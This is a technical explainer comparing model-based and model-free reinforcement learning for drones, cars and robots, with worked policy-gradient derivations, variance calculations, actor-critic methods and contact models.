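# Model-based versus model-free reinforcement learning in robotics and self-driving: contact, reacting drivers and large action spaces

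## What is the difference between learning a model and learning a policy?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system such as a robot arm or a self-driving car tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and changes its behaviour to raise later scores. A model-based method uses a model, either given or learned, to predict what each action will do, and chooses actions using those predictions. A model-free method adjusts the behaviour directly, without these predictions, until it scores well. Control engineers make a similar distinction between indirect and direct control. The choice matters most for physical machines, because their trials take time and wear out hardware, and a bad trial can hurt somebody.

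### A drone that must land

A drone hovering near a platform has to land on it. Francois Chaubard, a visiting partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator, uses this example in *World Models*, a 2026 Y Combinator talk with general partner Ankit Gupta. The task is simple enough to solve either by learning a model or by learning a policy.

The *state* $s_t$ is the situation at time step $t$. For the drone it is six numbers, three for position $p_t$ and three for velocity $v_t$. The *action* $a_t$ is what the agent does in that state, here a thrust with a strength and a direction. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action, and for the drone Newton's second law supplies them:

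$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \Delta t\left(\frac{a_t}{m} + g\right), \qquad p_{t+1} = p_t + \Delta t\, v_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta t^2\left(\frac{a_t}{m} + g\right)$$

where $m$ is the drone's mass, $g$ the downward acceleration of gravity and $\Delta t$ the length of a step. Where chance plays a part, the dynamics give a probability for each possible next state, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$.

A *reward* $r_t$ scores each step. The drone might lose points for distance from the platform, for speed, and a little for thrust. A *rollout* is a sequence of states and actions, real or simulated, and its *return* is the total reward along it, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below one. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives an action for each state. The *value function* estimates the return still to come:

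$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_t \sim \pi\right]$$

Chaubard illustrates value with a rocket returning to a launch pad with houses next to it. States inside a cone above the pad have high value, while states above the houses have low value even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

Chaubard lands the drone by *model predictive control* (MPC). The thrusts over the coming steps are the unknowns. Newton's equations express every later position and velocity in terms of them, and a solver looks for the thrusts that minimise

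$$\sum_t \|p^* - p_t\| + \|v^* - v_t\| + \lambda \|a_t\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|a_t\| \le a_{\max}$$

where $p^*$ and $v^*$ are the target position and velocity. A large $\lambda$ gives a thrifty descent, and $\lambda = 0$ a fast one. The dynamics are linear and every term of the cost is convex, which means bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms for the solver to get stuck in. The drone then executes only the first thrust, measures where it has ended up, and solves the problem again. This replanning, as Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, explains, lets the controller correct for noise and for errors in the model.

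In one dimension, we can work out a plan by hand, without flying the drone. The drone has a mass of one kilogram and moves along a horizontal axis in steps of one second, and the update simplifies to $p' = p + v$ and $v' = v + a$. It starts by hovering one metre short of the platform, so $p = -1$ and $v = 0$. A push of $+1$ leaves it at $-1$ but moving at $1$. A push of $-1$ then brings it to rest at $0$.

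Without the equations, the drone can start with a policy of the form $a = -(k_1 p + k_2 v)$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are adjustable numbers whose right values are unknown. The drone flies a rollout with slightly randomised thrusts and adds up the return. The algorithm then shifts $k_1$ and $k_2$ towards the variations that scored better than usual, and the drone flies again. If the return doesn't penalise thrust, $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 2$ reproduce the two-step landing exactly. A learner can find these values without representing mass, force or Newton's law.

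Recht's 2018 blog post *A Model, You Know What I Mean?* compared model-based and model-free learning on this one-dimensional drone, with a little noise added. Neither method was given the dynamics. The model-based method applied random thrusts for one rollout of ten steps, fitted the dynamics by least squares to three correct digits, and computed a nearly optimal controller from the fit. Policy gradient, the standard model-free way of adjusting a policy from sampled returns, needed about 4,000 rollouts before the median of ten runs matched that controller, and its worst run was still unstable after 5,000. Picking controllers at random from a box did better than policy gradient, even though each controller had only two parameters.

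The result is real but narrow. Linear dynamics with two state variables are about as easy to fit a model to as a problem can be, and Recht assumed that the home-made policy-gradient code had bugs. In the fuller survey, a model-free method that learns a value function (least-squares policy iteration) also found a good controller from ten samples on the same task, so the factor of thousands applies to policy gradient and not to model-free learning in general. However, on a considerably harder problem with three coupled heat sources, that same value-based method did worse than random search.

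### Two uses for a model

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) defines the two families as most of the field now does. Model-based reinforcement learning learns the dynamics from data and uses them for planning or for improving a policy. Model-free reinforcement learning estimates a policy, a value function or their gradients from data, without constructing the dynamics. Some model-based methods use known dynamics instead of learning them, as in the drone example, which used Newton's laws. A learned model, often a neural network that predicts future states or video frames, is usually called a *world model*.

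A model can be used in two ways. One is to plan with it at run time, as MPC does. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this decision-time planning and gives as examples MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and PlaNet, which plans inside a learned model. The other, called background planning, is to train a policy on imagined rollouts inside the model before the machine has to act. At run time the policy maps state to action directly, so an observer could not tell it from one learned by real trial and error.

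According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a planner can learn its model from data without any rewards and then pursue whatever goal it is given, but it chooses actions much more slowly than a learned policy does. A car on a motorway has to act quickly, so many systems combine the two by planning a few steps ahead and using a value function to estimate the rewards after that. Recht explains that the accuracy of the value function matters less as the planning horizon gets longer, and that a better value function allows a shorter horizon.

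Training inside a model also shows that the two labels can overlap. Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters (2013) point out in *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* that a model-free algorithm can run unchanged on a learned model of the robot instead of the robot itself. The update rule is still model-free, but the system as a whole is model-based. The danger is that the policy learns to exploit the model's errors. Deisenroth and colleagues mention learned models with negative masses or negative friction, which the policy search exploited, producing policies that performed poorly.

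The line between model-based and model-free algorithms is not sharp. Many model-free algorithms learn repeatedly from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, which Vernade and colleagues note can be read as a crude model of the dynamics. Recht points out that "model-free", in casual use, nearly always means that there is no model of the state transition, while the form of the policy or value function still involves many other assumptions. A workable test is to call an algorithm model-based if it learns the rule for the next state, plans with a rule it was given, or differentiates through one, and model-free if it does none of these and only observes how its trials turn out.

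### Cloning, simulators and implicit policies

Suppose a pilot lands the drone a hundred times while a recorder stores each state and the pilot's action in it. *Behaviour cloning* fits a policy to those pairs by supervised learning, typically by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

over the policy's parameters $\theta$. The result contains no explicit model of the dynamics. But it isn't reinforcement learning either. The formula has no reward in it, the drone makes no attempts of its own, and a clumsy landing in the recordings counts for as much as a graceful one.

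This matters because behaviour cloning is the basis of many *vision-language-action models*, the networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Chaubard describes making one by taking a language model, replacing the output layer that picks words with one that outputs actions, and training it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Cloning and reinforcement learning are often combined. Deisenroth and colleagues describe using demonstrations to set a policy's starting parameters, after which trial and error can improve on the demonstrator. Still, if a robot fails because it was trained only to copy people, its failure is weak evidence about what trial and error can do.

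Simulators cause a different confusion. Most people who train a robot with PPO (proximal policy optimization, the most widely used model-free policy-gradient algorithm in robotics) do so in a physics simulator. Engineers wrote that simulator, including its masses, joint limits, friction coefficients and laws of motion. Vernade and colleagues observe that it in effect acts as a generative model which the algorithm can query for data, although practitioners treat it as part of the environment and do not plan with it. The algorithm remains model-free, but the project as a whole relies on an engineer's model and can inherit its errors. Recht suspected this had happened in the standard walking benchmarks in MuJoCo, a popular simulator, where successful policies seemed to exploit the simulator's approximations more than they learned a reasonable walk.

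An experiment by Vernade and colleagues shows that a policy can depend on the dynamics it was trained in, even if it has no model of them. They trained a simulated two-legged runner, the Half-Cheetah, with soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together. It ran well after about 200,000 training steps. They then fixed the policy and halved the damping in all six joints, as lubricant might. Performance dropped drastically because the policy had learned torques that suited the original damping. To repair it, they had the policy output desired joint angles, which were still right, and added a low-level controller that tuned itself to the new damping.

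The term "implicit policy" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. People sometimes call a policy *implicit* because it acts without making explicit predictions, though its weights may encode some understanding of physics. Gupta uses the word in this sense for language models, which may have some implicit grasp of the world but no explicit representation of it. Robotics papers also use "implicit policy" for a network that assigns an energy to each state-action pair and acts by searching for the action with the lowest energy. Here, *implicit* has only the first meaning.

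### The argument for world models

Chaubard and Gupta start with sample efficiency, which is how much a system improves with each additional example or trial. Ideally, a system would need no samples, and they think known physics sometimes makes this possible. For example, engineers worked out how to reach the Moon without launching a million rockets. They say this works because the physics is differentiable. A small change in thrust produces a small, computable change in where the vehicle ends up, so an optimiser can use these changes to improve the plan step by step.

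Then Chaubard gives Gupta a second drone, with orders to ram the first. The next state now depends on Gupta's choice as well as on the thrust. "I can't backprop through your brain," Chaubard says. Backpropagation computes derivatives through a chain of functions. Without the derivative, he loses the tidy solution and has to "resort to" reinforcement learning, which he calls brutal and sprawling. Other drivers pose the same difficulty because they respond to what the car does.

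Without derivatives, a program can still look ahead by trying actions and seeing where they lead, as DeepMind's Go player AlphaGo did. Chaubard and Gupta argue that this won't carry over to a steering wheel and two pedals, let alone a robot arm, because there are far too many possible actions and far too little time. Copying human actions remains possible, but it needs recordings of those actions, which are expensive for robots, while ordinary video is plentiful. So a robot should learn from video how the world changes, learn the effect of its own actions from a much smaller set of recordings, and then practise inside the resulting world model or plan with it. Chaubard thinks human-level AI requires world models, and cites the growth of the neocortex in evolution as a precedent.

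The point about cheap video is good, and it doesn't depend on derivatives or the number of actions. The rest of the argument is less rigorous than it sounds.

Gupta's drone defeats a planner that needs derivatives of the dynamics. It does not defeat reinforcement learning, which is exactly what Chaubard reaches for next, and Vernade and colleagues state outright that the standard policy gradient requires no differentiation through the dynamics. Chaubard also runs together "stochastic" and "non-differentiable". A gust of wind is random, yet more thrust still moves the landing point smoothly. What makes Gupta troublesome is mostly that the drone does not *know* what he will do, and that is a gap in the model. (Nor does a lack of derivatives always stop a convex solver, as Chaubard claims. The distance term in his own landing cost has a kink at the platform itself.)

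AlphaGo looked ahead using the rules of Go, which are a perfect model of the board. If a huge action space makes this search impractical, that is a problem for a kind of model-based planning. It may or may not also be a problem for a policy network that outputs its action directly, without search.

In the Y Combinator talk, the model-free method that Chaubard and Gupta compare with world models is behaviour cloning. When Gupta asks how model-free and model-based reinforcement learning differ, Chaubard describes a policy that learns to map recorded states to recorded actions. "Model-free" usually refers to policies that improve by trial and error without a model, which the speakers don't test separately. Chaubard acknowledges that a world model trained almost entirely on cars going down roads may respond to a car steering at a house by turning the house into a highway. A policy trained in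 that world model would learn that steering at houses is harmless.

### The older dispute

Deisenroth and colleagues wrote in 2013 that model-free methods were more widely used in robotics at the time, despite needing many trials, because learning a policy is often easier than learning an accurate model of the robot. Two numbers were enough to land the drone, for example, whereas a full model of its aerodynamics would need many more.

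Recht took the opposite side in 2018, writing that in continuous control "we always have models" and that the idea of building a self-driving car from trial and error was ludicrous. Engineers know the mechanics of most machines they build, fitting the unknown parameters is laborious but feasible, and a coarse model is often enough for a nearly optimal controller. Recht also compared how many equations each time step supplies for learning. If the state has $d$ components, a step gives $d$ equations for fitting the dynamics, one per component, but only one for fitting a value function. Recht conceded, however, that nobody knew the limits of model-based learning any better than those of model-free learning.

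In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the example of driving beside a cliff. A person knows without trying it that turning the wheel to the right will send the car over the edge. LeCun said that a reinforcement learner starting from nothing, with no model of the world, would have to go over thousands of times to discover that this is a bad idea, thousands more to discover how to avoid it, and millions more to avoid it in every situation. His explanation resembles Recht's counting, in that a reward is one number given once in a while, whereas a video of what happened next contains an enormous amount of information.

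LeCun's learner does eventually stop driving off the cliff, so this is an argument about efficiency. If the falls happen in a simulator, they use computing time but destroy no cars. LeCun acknowledged this, saying that reinforcement learning on hard problems needs some way of simulating them. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can build a good enough simulator and how many falls the learner needs.

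Chaubard and Gupta trace the break in smooth physics to other people, but in robotics, contact can cause one without a second agent. Recht notes that the equations of a legged robot are well known but change whenever part of the robot touches something solid, because a new force suddenly appears. There are thus three reasons to expect a robot or a car to fail if it learns its policy directly: contact interrupts the derivatives of the dynamics, other agents adapt to what the machine does in ways it cannot differentiate or foresee, and there are too many possible actions to try them all.

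## Does learning a policy require differentiable dynamics?

Learning a policy does not require differentiable dynamics. The standard policy-gradient algorithms differentiate only the policy, which is a neural network and has derivatives by design. They treat everything that happens after the action, such as a foot hitting the ground or another driver braking, as a black box, and as a result they need many more samples.

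An algorithm that improves a policy in small steps needs the gradient of the expected return with respect to the policy's parameters, which gives the direction in which to shift them. A *zeroth-order gradient* estimates this using only the returns of sampled rollouts. A *first-order gradient* differentiates the return through the dynamics. The objection that nobody can differentiate through contact, or through another person's brain, applies only to the first-order gradient.

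### A gradient from returns alone

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\tau$ for a rollout of $T$ steps. The probability of a particular rollout is a product of the starting state's probability, the policy's choices and the responses of the world:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The expected return $J(\theta)$ weights the return $R(\tau)$ of each rollout by this probability. The return of a given sequence of states and actions is the same whatever policy produced it, so $\theta$ enters only through the probability:

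$$\nabla_\theta J = \int \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, d\tau$$

A robot can't sample this integral yet, because $\nabla_\theta p_\theta$ is not a probability. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which is just the chain rule for the logarithm, puts the probability back:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

The logarithm also turns the product into a sum:

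$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log p(s_0) + \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_{t} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

This is where the dynamics drop out. The first and last terms do not contain $\theta$, so their derivatives with respect to $\theta$ are zero, and what remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{t} R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Ronald Williams published the resulting algorithm as REINFORCE in 1992, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* calls the formula the likelihood-ratio estimator. It also applies outside robotics. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) follows the same steps for language models, setting the same two terms to zero.

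The dynamics vanish from the formula because, for a given state and thrust, the probability of the drone's next state depends on physics, not on $k_1$ or $k_2$. Changing the policy still changes which states the drone visits. The formula accounts for this because the rollouts must come from the current policy, so the states it visits most often also appear most often in the average.

We can add normally distributed noise $w$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to each push of the one-dimensional drone, whose policy is $a = -(k_1 p + k_2 v)$. The derivative of the push's log-probability with respect to $k_1$ is then $-p\,w/\sigma^2$. If the noise makes a push 0.3 stronger when the drone is one metre short of the platform, at $p = -1$, the derivative is $+0.3/\sigma^2$. If the rollout then scores well, the update raises $k_1$, so the drone will push harder the next time it is short. The calculation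 uses the position, the noise and the score, but not Newton's law.

Stanford's lecture *Policy Gradients* (2026) describes the policy gradient as the imitation learning gradient weighted by reward. Unlike in behaviour cloning, the robot learns from its own actions, and good rollouts count more than bad ones.

### The chain that a first-order gradient needs

To get a first-order gradient, write the dynamics as a function, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, and the action as $a_t = \mu_\theta(s_t) + w_t$, where $\mu_\theta$ is the policy's intended action. Draw all the noise $w_t$ in advance. The whole rollout is now an ordinary function of $\theta$, so a computer can differentiate its return directly:

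$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = \sum_t \left(\frac{\partial r_t}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial r_t}{\partial a_t}\frac{da_t}{d\theta}\right)$$

The derivative of each state depends on the derivative of the one before it:

$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta} = A_t \frac{ds_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\frac{\partial \mu_\theta}{\partial \theta}, \qquad A_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\frac{\partial \mu_\theta}{\partial s_t}$$

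The influence of the action at step $k$ on the state at a later step $t$ is therefore a product, $A_{t-1}A_{t-2}\cdots A_{k+1}\,\partial f/\partial a_k$, and every factor contains a derivative of the dynamics. For the drone all the factors are the same small matrix:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -k_1 & 1-k_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 2$, the square of this matrix is zero, so the initial error is gone after two steps, as in the two-step landing.

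The advantage is that one rollout gives the derivative of the outcome with respect to every parameter. A zeroth-order method gets one number from the same rollout and has to compare many rollouts to infer which direction to change the parameters. The disadvantage is that differentiating through the rollout requires $f$ and its derivatives. *PIPPS* (2019), a paper on policy search with a learned model, states that this kind of gradient is not applicable to the model-free case because it requires known or estimated dynamics.

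### A jump worked by hand

Suppose the drone's only decision is where to land. It aims at a point $\theta$, measured in metres from the platform's edge, and lands at $\theta + w$, where $w$ is standard normal noise. The reward is 1 if it lands on the platform ($\theta + w \ge 0$) and 0 if it misses. It currently aims a metre short, at $\theta = -1$. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of jump in reward as its basic counterexample to first-order gradients.

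The reward has a jump, but the *expected* reward doesn't. It is the probability that the noise exceeds 1, about 0.159, and this probability rises smoothly as the drone aims closer to the platform. Its derivative is the height of the normal density:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\Pr(\theta + w \ge 0) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\theta^2/2} = 0.242 \quad \text{at } \theta = -1$$

So the right answer is "aim further forward", with strength 0.242.

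A first-order sample is the derivative of the reward at the point where the drone landed. Moving that point very slightly doesn't change whether the drone is on the platform, so the derivative is 0 unless the drone lands exactly on the edge, which has probability 0. Every sample is therefore 0, and so is their average, so training never changes the drone's aim. Because the samples are identical, the problem can't be detected from their spread.

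A zeroth-order sample is the reward multiplied by $w$. About 84% of landings miss and contribute 0. The rest contribute $w$, which is at least 1, and their contribution to the average is

$$\int_1^\infty w\, \frac{e^{-w^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, dw = \frac{e^{-1/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = 0.242$$

This equals the true gradient, but single samples are noisy. Their mean square is 0.401, so their variance is $0.401 - 0.242^2 = 0.342$, and the standard error after $N$ landings is $\sqrt{0.342/N}$. Reducing it to 10% of the gradient takes about 584 landings.

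An engineer might remove the jump by letting the reward rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 across a strip one centimetre wide. This makes the reward continuous and the first-order gradient correct on average. However, only about one landing in 413 hits the strip, where the derivative is 100. The rest give a derivative of zero, so a batch of fifty landings will usually contain only zeros. Suh and colleagues use the term *empirical bias* for this situation, in which an estimate that is correct in the long run looks precise but is wrong at any realistic number of samples.

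The first-order gradient does much better when the reward is smooth, for example when the drone loses points equal to the square of its distance from a target at 0. The table shows how many landings each estimator needs for a standard error of 10%, with $\theta = -1$, standard normal noise and no further refinements.

| Reward for landing at $x$ | True gradient | First-order | Zeroth-order |
|---|---|---|---|
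| 1 if $x \ge 0$, otherwise 0 | 0.242 | never succeeds | 584 |
| The same, with a 1 cm ramp | 0.242 | about 41,000 | about 584 |
| $-x^2$ | 2 | 100 | 750 |

The zeroth-order column is nearly the same for the jump and the ramp because the estimator uses only the reward's value, not its slope.

### When the estimates are right on average

Suh and colleagues prove two lemmas that extend this to whole rollouts. An estimator is *unbiased* if its average over infinitely many samples equals the true gradient.

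The zeroth-order gradient is unbiased even if the dynamics and costs (rewards with the sign reversed) are discontinuous, provided that normally distributed noise is added to the actions, the starting state has finite moments, the policy is continuously differentiable, and the dynamics and costs grow no faster than some polynomial. The proof also covers deterministic dynamics, as in a typical physics simulator, because the noise in the actions is enough.

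For the first-order gradient, they also require the costs to be continuously differentiable and the dynamics to be *locally Lipschitz*, meaning that near any point, a small change in the state or action changes the next state by at most some fixed multiple of that change. A locally Lipschitz function can have kinks, as the absolute value does at zero, but it can't have jumps. So even for first-order methods, the problem is jumps rather than non-differentiability in general. Kinks don't distort the average gradient, because the noise almost never puts a rollout exactly on one. Rollouts almost never land exactly on a jump either, but the reward changes abruptly there, and the average gradient is wrong because the samples miss that change.

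Both lemmas concern the expected return with the noise included. Training therefore optimizes the policy to act with slight noise, which may make it safer near an edge and less precise elsewhere. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* that "unbiased" refers to the objective inside the simulator. If the simulated friction is wrong, an unbiased gradient still optimizes the policy for that friction.

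Being right on average is also a weak guarantee, as the 584 landings suggest. Suh and colleagues bound the variance of the zeroth-order gradient as follows:

$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{B_V^2 B_\pi^2}{N}\cdot\frac{Hn}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts, $H$ the number of steps in each, $n$ the number of action dimensions and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. $B_V$ is the largest possible size of the return, and $B_\pi$ limits how strongly the policy's output responds to its parameters. For the jump all of these are 1, so the bound for a single landing is 1, and the actual variance is 0.342.

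The bound contains no derivative of the dynamics. The noise at each step is independent of the noise at every other step, so the cross terms average to zero and the contributions of the steps add up. A first-order gradient multiplies the contributions instead, so stiff contact or chaotic motion can make its variance enormous. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026), a paper on training robots in differentiable simulators, likewise describes the zeroth-order gradient as robust to non-smooth contact, but with variance that grows with the horizon and the action dimension.

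The bound can grow faster than $Hn$. If each step can earn up to one point, the largest return is proportional to $H$, so the bound grows with the cube of the horizon.

The bound also doesn't account for how small the gradient might be. Suppose the drone still aims a metre short, but its noise has a standard deviation of 25 centimetres instead of a metre. Only about one landing in 32,000 reaches the platform. The estimator is still unbiased, but a 10% standard error now requires about 3.2 million landings. A zeroth-order method can learn to cross a jump only if its random actions sometimes cross it. This is the problem of sparse rewards, and it would be just as bad if the centimetre-wide ramp replaced the jump. A robot that never happens to touch the door handle has an exploration problem, which differentiable physics would not solve by itself.

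### Cutting the variance with baselines

The simplest improvement is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the return, so that the update depends on whether a rollout did better or worse than expected. The Stanford lecture gives the example of a simulated humanoid whose reward is its forward speed. If it falls forwards in one rollout and runs forwards in another, both returns are positive, and the plain formula makes both behaviours more likely. Subtracting the average return makes the actions that caused the fall less likely.

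Subtracting a constant doesn't bias the gradient, because the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

In the landing example, subtracting a baseline equal to the average reward, 0.159, reduces the required landings from 584 to about 410. The best constant baseline, 0.401, reduces them to about 310. Suh and colleagues use the return of a rollout without noise as the baseline. This works well in many problems, but here a drone that aims a metre short and flies without noise always misses, so the baseline is 0 and the required landings stay at 584.

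A second improvement uses causality. An action can't affect rewards already received, so each action needs to be weighted only by the rewards that follow it. In the lecture's example, a humanoid takes a large step backwards and then a small one forwards. Its total return is negative, so the plain formula discourages both steps. Counting only later rewards encourages the forward step.

Since the baseline may depend on the state, the natural choice is the value function $V(s)$. Subtracting it leaves the *advantage*, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. PPO uses an estimate of the advantage. Algorithms fit the value function, a neural network, to observed returns, so this step needs no derivatives of the dynamics either.

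Even so, the gradient remains imprecise. The basic algorithm also has to discard its rollouts after every update, because the formula requires samples from the current policy. PPO reuses each batch for several updates. It weights each action by how likely the new policy is to take it, relative to the policy that collected the data, and limits these weights so that moving far from that earlier policy doesn't improve the training objective further.

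### Why actor-critic methods differentiate the critic

Some popular model-free algorithms send a gradient through the action, but they do not need differentiable dynamics because they differentiate a learned function of the action instead.

DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, trains two networks. The *actor* $\mu_\theta(s)$ is the policy. The *critic* $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Each recorded transition supplies a training target for the critic:

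$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \mu_\theta(s')\big)$$

The critic learns to reduce the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $y$. This takes the next state $s'$ as a recorded fact and does not ask how $s'$ would have changed with a different action. The actor then follows the slope of the critic:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_s\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\, \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\right]$$

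Both factors are derivatives of neural networks. The critic's derivative with respect to the action replaces the long product of dynamics derivatives, because the critic estimates the total reward that follows the action.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm behind the Half-Cheetah that failed when its joints lost damping, does this with a random policy. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) explains how. The policy network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The action is the mean plus the standard deviation times a random number, squeezed into the allowed range by a further function. With the random number held fixed, the action is differentiable in the policy's parameters, so the gradient can pass from the critic through the action to those parameters. The first-order gradient above uses the same method, but with the physics in place of a learned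 critic. SAC also rewards the policy for staying random, which helps with exploration.

Recorded transitions remain usable after the policy changes, so DDPG and SAC can learn from old data and tend to need fewer trials than PPO. However, their gradients are not guaranteed to be unbiased. The critic is trained to match values, and a network can have nearly correct values with badly wrong slopes. In the landing example, a critic that reproduced the jump perfectly would be flat on both sides of the edge, and the actor would be as stuck as the first-order method. The actor has a slope to follow only because the critic can't fit the jump exactly. Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is no longer guaranteed with neural networks, and their simplest version was unstable until they added slowly changing copies of both networks to compute the targets.

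With one set of hyperparameters, DDPG learned more than 20 simulated tasks, including legged locomotion, gripping, striking a puck and driving a car. Lillicrap and colleagues found that it was competitive with, and sometimes beat, a planner that had full access to the simulator's dynamics and their derivatives. The tasks were all simulated, and the comparison covers the quality of the final policy, not the amount of data used. Still, the results show that DDPG does not strictly need the derivatives of contact.

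### What remains of the argument

Chaubard's complaint that he can't backpropagate through Gupta's brain applies equally to a planner and to a policy trained by first-order gradients through a simulator. A zeroth-order method doesn't need to, because Gupta's behavior is part of $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, whose derivative with respect to the policy parameters is zero.

That term is zero only if Gupta's response to a given state and action doesn't depend on the drone's policy, a condition that matters for traffic. He may react in any way he likes to the drone's position, speed and thrust. But if he studies the drone over many flights and changes his strategy to suit its habits, his response does depend on its policy. The term is then no longer zero, and a policy gradient that ignores it moves the drone toward the best response to Gupta's earlier strategy. An adapting opponent is therefore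 a real problem for model-free learning, but the problem comes from shifting dynamics and would remain even if his reactions varied smoothly with the drone's state and action.

Zeroth-order policy gradients, which don't use derivatives of the dynamics, also need many samples, but contact is not the cause. Recht's policy gradient needed about 4,000 rollouts on a drone with linear dynamics and no contact. These methods need the extra samples even when derivatives exist and are easy to compute. When derivatives are missing or misleading, first-order methods suffer more, so jumps in the physics favour the zeroth-order gradient in that comparison.

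The number of samples matters more on a real robot than in a simulator. A simulator can run 584 one-step landings almost instantly, but a real drone that lands once a minute would need nearly ten hours to get the same single gradient estimate, for one parameter, with a 10% error.

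## What does contact do to a robot's equations of motion?

Contact splits a robot's equations of motion into pieces. One set of equations applies while a foot is in the air, another when it stands firmly on the ground, and a third when it slips. The motion is usually smooth within each piece, but at the borders between pieces its derivatives change abruptly, and sometimes the motion itself jumps.

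### Three laws and three modes

*A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that practical contact models reproduce only two effects: surfaces don't pass through each other, and rubbing dissipates energy. Robot simulators reproduce these effects without modeling the atoms that push surfaces apart. For rigid bodies, three laws describe the two effects. At a point where two surfaces touch, let $f_n$ be the force pushing them apart, $v_n$ the speed at which they separate, $f_t$ the friction force and $v_t$ the sliding velocity.

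The *Signorini condition* rules out pulling and penetration:

$$0 \le f_n \perp v_n \ge 0$$

The symbol $\perp$ means that the product of the two quantities is zero, so the ground can push on a foot or the foot can leave the ground, but not both at once.

*Coulomb's law* limits friction to a fixed proportion $\mu$ of the normal force:

$$\|f_t\| \le \mu f_n$$

With $\mu = 0.6$, a foot that presses down with 100 newtons can resist up to 60 newtons sideways. In three dimensions, the permitted forces form a cone called the *friction cone*.

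The *maximum dissipation principle* fixes the friction force during sliding. Friction removes energy as fast as the cone allows, so it acts at full strength, directly against the motion:

$$f_t = -\mu f_n \frac{v_t}{\|v_t\|}$$

Together, the laws leave three possible *contact modes*:

| Mode | Motion | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Separated | $v_n > 0$ | none |
| Sticking | $v_n = 0$, $v_t = 0$ | anywhere in the friction cone |
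| Sliding | $v_n = 0$, $v_t \ne 0$ | on the edge of the cone, against the motion |

A simulator has to solve for contact modes, forces and velocities together. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contact Models in Robotics* that the mode depends on the velocity at the end of the time step, which itself depends on the contact forces.

### Derivatives within one mode

Differentiating these equations requires holding the mode fixed. A sticking contact has zero velocity, so the derivative of its velocity is zero, and a separated contact has zero force, so the derivative of its force is zero. These derivatives are correct for small changes, but they don't show what would happen in another mode.

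*Leveraging Randomized Smoothing for Optimal Control of Nonsmooth Dynamical Systems* (Le Lidec, Schramm and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to lift a cube off the floor. A slight upward pull doesn't move the cube, so the derivative of its height with respect to the pull is zero at the first time step and, by the chain rule, at every later one. An optimiser that starts with no pull and follows the derivative never lifts the cube.

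*DiffContact* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated one-kilogram point mass with three tasks: rising to a target above the ground, reaching a target to the side, and using friction with the ground to brake. With exact derivatives, the optimiser reached none of the targets. With only the Signorini condition softened in the derivatives, the mass lifted off but failed the other two tasks, which also need derivatives for sideways motion. Softening the whole friction law in the derivatives solved all three. The simulated motion obeyed the same hard contact laws throughout, so the different results came from the derivatives.

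A planner might instead try every mode. A robot with four feet has $3^4 = 81$ combinations at each step, which gives $81^{20}$, or about $10^{38}$, sequences over 20 steps. The problem is worse for robot hands, where turning an object can involve trillions of contact modes, according to *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (Pang, Suh and colleagues, 2022).

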